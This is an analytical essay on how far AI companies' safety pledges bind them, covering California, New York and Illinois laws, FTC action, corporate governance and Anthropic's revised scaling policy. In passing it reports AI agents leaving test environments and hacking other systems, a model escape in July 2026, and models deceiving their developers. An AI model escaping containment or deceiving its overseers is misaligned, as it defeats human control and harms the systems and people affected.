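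A deadline like this makes gradual change hard to challenge. OpenAI dropped openness from its mission in 2018, created its for-profit arm in 2019 and began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. A donor who sued over the first of these steps would have had little harm to show, but one who waited for the later steps could have missed the deadline. Murray and Andhov concluded from the case that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce a non-profit's duties. Most individuals would not have got as far as Musk did, because the public generally has no right to sue a charity for straying from its purpose.

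### Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 computing operations. California's law, SB 53, requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how they set danger thresholds, choose safeguards and protect unreleased model weights (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

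| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who can seek penalties for breaking a framework | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
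| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws require a company to follow its own framework. If the company reinterprets the wording, the attorney general can ask a court to decide what the words mean, which was impossible when frameworks were purely voluntary. But the company may rewrite its framework at any time without anyone's permission, even to weaken it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

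The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model whose safeguards were in dispute. The group couldn't sue, because only California's attorney general can seek a penalty. Wilson Sonsini notes one exception, which is that employees who work on the risks the law covers can sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. These employees may be the most likely to know that a company has broken its framework.

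SB 53 also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. A company that loses control of a model has to report the loss only if someone dies or is injured, or if the case fits another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. This helps explain why the law's disclosure rules didn't cover the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, which injured nobody.

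The fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it took in the equivalent of California's maximum penalty roughly every eight minutes. The fine alone would rarely justify delaying a release, but a court could find several violations at once, and a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents. New York originally set its maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut both by 90% before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

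The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. At Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion. The Act itself sets the basic duties, so a developer can't escape them by rewriting its policy. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over agents that had left test environments and hacked other systems.

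### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

A law that requires a company to follow its own framework is only as strict as that framework. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the bill would formalise. A reader could easily have assumed that this policy would become the framework Anthropic was legally required to follow.

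In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. On this reading, California can enforce few of Anthropic's promises, because the detailed ones are in the voluntary policy.

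In its defence, Anthropic says the two documents have different purposes. The compliance framework addresses what regulators ask about, including cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which version 3.0 of the voluntary policy left out. The voluntary policy describes what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic adds that it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It also says it doesn't use SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

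This is a fair reason to have two documents. If Anthropic had to defend every sentence of an ambitious policy in court, it would probably write a less ambitious one. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic promised so little in the compliance framework. It already had filters against biological weapons and intended to keep them, so it could have made a legally binding commitment to them with almost no extra burden.

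In the post introducing its compliance framework, Anthropic wrote that the law would ensure companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months afterwards it openly dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 would have allowed this change even if Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework. Keeping the policy separate from the legal framework matters more when a company breaks a promise without withdrawing it. Anthropic's biological filters were off for its contractors until April 2026, including at least the first three months that SB 53 was in force. If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been the legal framework, California's attorney general could have treated this as a violation.

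SB 53 may still apply to the voluntary policy, because its ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk isn't limited to the compliance framework. Anthropic could therefore be liable for falsely claiming to have followed the policy, though not simply for failing to follow it. The ban excludes good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

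Gallagher argues that someone other than the companies should write the standards, as in accounting, where an independent board writes the rules for American companies' accounts and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has defended SB 53's flexibility, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best safeguards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical rules, and points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies work out the methods.

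New York may get more detailed frameworks from AI developers than California does. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Department of Financial Services also has broad power to make rules under the Act. The department could conceivably use that power to reject a framework that only names risk levels.

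Illinois will add outside auditors in 2028, under rules described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Such an audit could well find a lapse like the one with Anthropic's contractors, but only if the framework had promised filters. Gallagher expects a company to pass its audit easily if it designed its framework to be undemanding.

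### False statements about safety

The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The commission, or FTC, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company didn't intend to. Suppose a developer advertises that it screens every conversation for biological weapons, but a forgotten setting has turned the screening off for some users. The FTC could act on this false advertisement if the claim mattered to customers' decisions. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a company that sincerely promised to pause and later publicly withdrew the promise.

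The FTC has used this power against a safety claim about AI. In November 2024 it alleged that Evolv, which sells AI-based weapon scanners, had exaggerated what the scanners could detect. One school's scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let certain schools cancel their contracts. It paid no fine, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Breaking an FTC order costs far more. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the commission accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

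In summer 2026 the FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law. It demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. Axios reported in October that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be expensive and could change how it designs its models. A demand for documents lets the FTC compare a company's public statements with its internal records, though it isn't an accusation. The researchers who scored the White House commitments could see only what companies had published.

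Anthropic's stock market listing also gives shareholders a reason to check its statements. If they lose money, they can sue over misleading statements that affected the share price, without waiting for a regulator to act.

Liability for false statements could discourage companies from saying anything precise. A company's lawyers will tend to prefer "we take safety seriously", which is almost impossible to disprove, to a claim that filters run on every conversation, which can turn out to be false. Anthropic's thin compliance framework and its decision to call the items in its safety roadmap goals rather than commitments are consistent with this, though the company gives other reasons for both.

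The effect has limits. The three state laws require large developers to publish a framework, so they can't stay silent, and the good-faith exception protects those that make honest mistakes. Business customers also want specific assurances before they trust a model with their data. Vagueness seems most likely in promises about what a company will do at some future level of danger, because customers rarely ask for these promises and the company doesn't yet know what keeping them will require.

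### Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public's. The law lets directors decide how much weight to give each. Directors meet this duty if they have no personal stake in a decision and inform themselves properly, unless no sensible person would approve the decision.

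Only shareholders can enforce this duty, and they normally need to own at least 2% of the company. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Anthropic's listing has therefore made it much easier for a group of investors to challenge its board, though they would still have to show that the directors had not balanced the interests at all, or had balanced them absurdly. A court could order the directors to reconsider, but the law sets no fine.

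OpenAI's directors have less freedom on safety than Anthropic's because of the conditions that Delaware and California imposed. They are supposed to ignore lost sales when they consider the danger of releasing a model, while Anthropic's directors may weigh one against the other.

Anthropic relies more on who its directors are. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has a special class of shares that lets it choose some of the directors, and Anthropic designed this power to grow until the trust could choose a majority. In May 2025, the trust chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, as a director. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic can't refuse a director they choose simply because its investors would prefer someone else.

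These directors, however, have the same duty to balance interests as the rest of the board, and nothing obliges them to vote for caution. Anthropic also explained when it announced the trust in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Some investors may want that safeguard in case the trustees act foolishly, but it also makes the trust's independence depend partly on the shareholders it is supposed to restrain.

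Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trust one more role. Williams and Freund explain that if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model partly because competitors' models already create much of the same danger, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report that makes this argument. This is a real check on the reasoning Anthropic used when it dropped its promise to pause, but it comes from the policy rather than the law, and Anthropic can rewrite the policy.

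## Does the record on product philosophies justify distrust of safety commitments?

The law enforces few of the promises that AI companies make about dangerous models, so outsiders have to decide for themselves how much to rely on the rest. One guide is how the companies have treated their other statements. Google deleted its pledge on weapons, and OpenAI its ban on military use, once defence contracts had become attractive. A sceptic would expect their safety commitments to go the same way, and could argue for this in steps:

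1. AI companies have dropped or narrowed their stated philosophies when these became costly.
2. Safety commitments are statements by the same companies, under the same pressures.
3. A safety commitment matters most when keeping it costs most.
4. Outsiders should therefore discount safety commitments most heavily on exactly those occasions.

This argument doesn't require anyone to have lied. It also lets an outsider believe a company's promise to publish test results while doubting its promise to stop training a model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a stronger claim from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, that AI companies renege on expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due". Yudkowsky could recall only one exception. His claim is too strong, since Anthropic kept its two limits on military use and lost the Pentagon's business.

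### Why expensive promises are hard to believe

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn from someone who knows more but wants something different. The model assumes "cheap talk", meaning that no message directly affects the speaker's payoff.

Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger, while the developer wants them 0.1 more lenient. If the regulator took the developer's numbers at face value, the developer would always understate the danger, so the regulator can't rely on exact reports. At most, the developer can credibly report which of two ranges its model falls in, "fairly safe" below 0.7 or "dangerous" above it. The regulator then sets the strictness at 0.35 or 0.85, the middle of each range.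 A developer at exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport. Once the developer wants rules 0.25 more lenient than the regulator does, its reports carry no information. The gap between what they want probably widens as a model becomes more valuable, which may be when the regulator most needs to know how dangerous the model is.

Making a sacrifice to back up a statement makes it more believable only if an insincere speaker would have to sacrifice more. Michael Spence showed this in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose employers would pay able workers 2 and others 1, but can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able one 1. If employers pay the higher wage only to people with 1.5 units, able workers get the education because it costs them 0.75 and raises their wage by 1. Less able workers don't, because it would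 cost them 1.5 for the same raise. Employers can therefore identify able workers by their education, even if nobody learns anything at college.

A sincere company and an insincere one can publish a promise to pause equally easily, so the promise doesn't help outsiders tell them apart. Actually pausing might, because a company that cares about the danger has more reason to accept the lost sales. But outsiders can't see whether a company will pause until a situation calls for it, and they usually have to decide whether to trust the company before then.

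Even a sincere company may not want to keep its promise when the time comes. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) described this problem, *time inconsistency*, in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain, so it declares that it will never build dams there. Once the houses exist, protecting them is the better policy, and people who foresee this build anyway. A promise to pause is similar. The company gains recruits and goodwill when it makes the promise, so by the time a dangerous model arrives, it has already had most of those benefits and mainly stands to lose by pausing. The government in the example means well throughout, so a broken promise is not by itself evidence of bad faith.

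### A pledge backed by a reputation worth 3

Suppose a developer has pledged not to release a model without strong safeguards, and breaking the pledge would cost it $300 million as customers leave and staff resign. If it cares only about money, it will keep the pledge when waiting for the safeguards costs $100 million and break it when waiting costs $1 billion. If waiting costs $100 million for each of its first nine models and $1 billion for the tenth, it will have a perfect record of keeping its pledge when it reaches the tenth.

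More generally, the developer keeps its pledge if

cost of keeping < chance that outsiders notice a breach × (reputational loss + fine)

| What surrounds the pledge | Expected loss from breaking it | Keeping costs 1 | Keeping costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders notice every breach | 3 | Kept | Broken |
| Outsiders notice one breach in five | 0.6 | Broken | Broken |
| They notice one in five, and there is a fine of 8 | 2.2 | Kept | Broken |
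| An audit finds every breach, and there is a fine of 8 | 11 | Kept | Kept |

An audit without a fine is enough for the cheap promise but has no effect on the expensive one. A large fine isn't enough either if authorities rarely have grounds to impose it, so audits and fines work much better together. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.01 on this scale, too small to change anything in the table.

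Anthropic has moved partway towards the audit by admitting outside evaluators, who now include the testing organisations METR and SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). These evaluators may well catch breaches that people without their access would miss, but they can't impose fines.

A rival's matching pledge lowers the cost of keeping the promise. Suppose that 8 of the 10 a company loses by waiting is business lost to a rival that carries on. If the rival waits too, keeping the pledge costs only 2, and the 3 the company would lose in reputation is enough to make it wait. But a company that releases its model while its rival waits might also win some of the rival's customers. If that would bring in 5, waiting costs 7, and both companies break their pledges. A fine would have to exceed 4 to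 prevent this, compared with 7 if the rival had pledged nothing. Matching pledges therefore reduce the fine needed, but they may not remove the need for one.

Dario Amodei believes that competition for staff can produce some of this matching without any agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then become more interested in those practices. This is plausible for a practice such as publishing a risk report, but it seems much less likely for a pause, which would hurt a rival far more than losing a few good candidates.

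### Changing course can be learning

The record of abandoned philosophies looks less damning if companies changed course because they had learned something. AI has changed so fast that a company that never revised its policies would probably be following some bad ones. Eight months after the first version of its policy, Anthropic wrote in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it expected "to learn a great deal" and was already working on an update.

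Outsiders can't read a company's motives, but they can check whether its changes to promises look like the result of learning. A company that has learned something should be able to show evidence. Learning should also sometimes make promises stricter, and it shouldn't always happen just when a promise becomes hard to keep. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 fits this description fairly well, because the company watched for misuse, found little and then published the full model. Google's deletion of its weapons pledge doesn't fit, because its executives cited competition between countries and did not argue that AI weapons had turned out to be less harmful than Google thought in 2018. xAI made an exception to its limit on dishonest models one week after publishing the limit, which left little time to learn anything.

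Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is a mixed case. The company could point to a long laboratory trial that had failed to settle how dangerous its models were. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, says he began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it happened, so it wasn't a last-minute excuse for releasing a particular model. But Anthropic removed the promises that could have become most burdensome and kept those it was already meeting.

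Knowing why a company changed one commitment helps a good deal in predicting whether it will keep the next. If it found a design flaw, it may keep a better-designed commitment, but if it found the commitment too burdensome, it will probably back out again.

### Safety promises are more specific, and other people look after them

A safety commitment, such as xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty, usually gives outsiders more to check than a product philosophy does. In the invented example, making a promise precise raises the chance that outsiders notice a breach but doesn't make the promise easier to keep, so precision helps mainly with promises that are easy or moderately hard to keep.

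Different people may also be responsible for a company's product philosophy and its safety commitments. The product philosophy often belongs to the chief executive and marketing staff, who have good reason to update it when the product changes. Anthropic's safety policy has a dedicated official, the Responsible Scaling Officer. According to *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of the revision, this official takes part in decisions across the company that could weaken its protections against misuse. Officials whose job is to defend a promise are likely to defend it harder than the people who announced it.

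The people who guard a company's safety policy can still be overruled or change their minds. Amodei and Anthropic's board unanimously approved the revision that dropped the company's promise to pause, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a TIME report. Karnofsky, who pressed hardest for the change, was one of the policy's guardians and had been working on it full-time for about a year. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule their Safety Advisory Group.

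Companies can also face stronger pressure to keep safety commitments than to stick to product philosophies. A company that praised open models and then closes its next one disappoints some developers, but a company whose model helps someone make a biological weapon might not survive. Self-interest therefore gives companies a reason to keep some safety promises even when doing so requires large sacrifices. That reason is much weaker when the danger is uncertain or falls mainly on other people, or when a rival seems about to create it anyway.

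### What a pledge can do before a company drops it

Karnofsky's best evidence for such policies is what Anthropic did under its old one. He believes the company's defences against jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards) became stronger than they would have without something very like the policy. Researchers worked on the classifiers that block dangerous biological questions largely because the policy created pressure to have them.

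Besides building the classifiers, engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to handle complaints that the filters blocked harmless questions, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and get cloud partners to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. A published goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate. Later, when somebody proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report.

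This is an insider's account, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved without the policy. Karnofsky isn't sure that the work on jailbreaks deserved all the effort. But his explanation fits the invented example closely. He says the policy never needed to be ironclad, because companies try to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a public standard. That embarrassment is the 3 in the example, so it can get a company to do things that cost 1 or 2, some of which may prevent serious harm.

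The same account describes a commitment whose burden was nearer 10. Karnofsky expected Anthropic to need defences against state-backed thieves within about two years, and saw no way to build them in time without a long pause or something close to it. Staff could attempt projects that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement didn't take effect soon. The requirement had little useful effect even before Anthropic dropped it, and Karnofsky concluded that a public goal works best when it is "ambitious but achievable".

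It also created a temptation to deny that the pledge applies, which the invented example leaves out. Suppose openly breaking the pledge does 3 units of harm to a company's reputation, while a doubtful denial does only 1. The company will then prefer denial whenever keeping the pledge would do it more than 1 unit of harm. Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic, and OpenAI may have given in to it when it claimed that its framework was "ambiguous". A severe penalty for breaking a pledge can increase the pressure, unless someone other than the company decides whether the pledge applies.

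Safety commitments can therefore matter even when keeping them costs a company little. This doesn't refute the sceptic's argument, which is about cases where a promise would require a company to hold back a very profitable model. But a government that ignored voluntary commitments altogether would lose something useful.

### Was Anthropic's revision a breach of trust?

Karnofsky defends the revision mainly by arguing that nobody knows enough to write good binding rules years in advance. A company that guesses wrong must either do something unhelpful or break its word. He wants as much safety as possible for a given amount of "business pain", because rules that impose heavy burdens for small benefits turn people against safety work in general.

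He also thinks that pausing alone could backfire. Anthropic probably couldn't prove that its models were dangerous, so other people would think it deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He allows that a pause might be right in some future circumstances, but he has described them only in a private document, so outsiders can't use it to predict what the company will do.

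Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the competitive argument more bluntly, telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. He denied that the company was making a U-turn, and said that if all its competitors were openly handling catastrophic risks properly, Anthropic would do at least as well.

Mowshowitz agrees with some of this. He thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change early instead of waiting until it wanted to release a dangerous model. He also says that almost none of the critics wanted the company to follow a bad rule purely because it had promised to. But he objects that people had relied on the promise, partly because Anthropic's employees told them they could. One employee, Evan Hubinger, had rebuked a critic online for doubting the policy and insisted that the conditions for a pause were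 "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He seems to have been more careful about this than his colleagues, as Habryka says. But other supporters did present a pause as part of the purpose. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay by an early advocate, said that such policies reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely if protections weren't ready. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and supports the new version, conceded that the company's text and many of its employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and he called this poor judgement. He also accepted that the policy had helped somewhat to recruit people worried about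 safety.

Mowshowitz's argument about trust is stronger. Even if the old rule was as flawed as Karnofsky says, someone who took a job at Anthropic because of it would still have been misled. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a promise is bad, though he accepts that revisions should meet some resistance. Mowshowitz points out that nothing enforced the promise except people's anger if it was broken. If observers stopped being angry whenever the company had a decent argument, the 3 in the invented example would shrink towards zero, and the company would abandon even the promises that are easy to keep.

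Williams and Freund initially disliked the revision but came to favour it on balance. They argued that if Anthropic had kept the pledge, it could have either honoured it and fallen behind or used the exception for reckless competitors. The exception would have given it a reason to claim that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred that Anthropic drop the pledge openly. They were less troubled than others because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, but they added that a company that thinks it can't act safely alone should push harder for regulation.

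Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed threshold, danger could increase gradually without ever reaching a point at which anyone had to stop.

Gallagher recounts a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies. The two would probably consider this dispute irrelevant, because they think investors' demands matter much more than what Hubinger or Karnofsky sincerely believed. The revision bears out their prediction but does not clearly support their explanation. Karnofsky and Kaplan both describe fear of falling behind other developers, and neither says that investors demanded the change, though Anthropic would have an obvious reason not to mention such a demand.

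Anthropic's behavior in late 2026 fits their explanation less well. The company paused the general release of new models and also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, for its next one by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

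Investors didn't seem to mind the pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened that day. Investors may have been reacting instead to rumours of an encryption breakthrough at the company, which had circulated all weekend. But if a delay pleases shareholders, it isn't a very costly signal in Spence's sense, because a company that cared nothing for safety might also delay.

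In April, Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. The six-week delay is probably too short to settle whether he was, though Anthropic said it might wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough by January. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company sometimes does admirable things at substantial cost and at other times deeply disappoints him. The delay also complicates the case for written promises, since Anthropic slowed down only after removing its promise to pause.

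### What happened to voluntary promises in other industries

AI companies have made safety commitments for only a few years, and there are few such commitments to study. Older industries offer much larger samples.

After a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, the American chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care. Members of the industry's main trade association promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and other matters, but in the 1990s the programme had no outside inspections or explicit penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using government records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms. They measured whether each plant polluted more or less than others of its size and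 industry. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without sanctions, because firms can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

Firms that join a self-regulation programme may differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison could mislead. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Yet in a companion study, they found that membership made industrial accidents about 69% less likely. Accidents can damage the firm's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. AI companies may similarly be better at keeping promises that protect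 their own property, such as securing model weights, than promises that mostly benefit the public.

The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, made a much vaguer promise in August 2019, when 181 of its members signed a statement committing to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the signers' companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, only one said its board had. Chief executives normally take major decisions to the board, so most signers apparently didn't expect the statement to change much.

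In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita examined the governance documents of more than 100 signatories of the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose. Many had updated their guidelines since signing, but they generally added nothing that improved the position of employees or communities, and most kept language that put shareholders first. When shareholders proposed changes to carry out the statement, companies commonly replied that it didn't require any. The documents don't show how the companies treated their workers, but they suggest a simple check on an AI company's promise, which is whether its board approved it. Anthropic's board approved the company's policy, and later approved removing the promise to pause.

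Emissions targets are closer to safety frameworks because they contain numbers and dates. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies with targets due in 2020. About 60% met their targets, although the pandemic cut many firms' emissions that year and some of the targets may have been easy. Another 9% failed, and the remaining 31% stopped reporting on their targets without saying how they had turned out.

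The press reported on only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and the researchers found no significant fall in share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of media coverage. Announcing the targets had earlier improved both ratings and coverage. The companies therefore benefited when they made the promise and lost little that the researchers could detect when they broke it, much as Kydland and Prescott's theory would predict.

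Leading AI companies face more scrutiny than most firms with an emissions target, so breaking a promise probably damages their reputations more. Anthropic's revision made headlines within hours of being announced, but a commitment dropped without an announcement may get less attention. In the climate study, more than three targets disappeared for every one that a company admitted missing. The nearest equivalent in AI to a disappearing target is the safety framework that Mistral promised in Seoul and never published.
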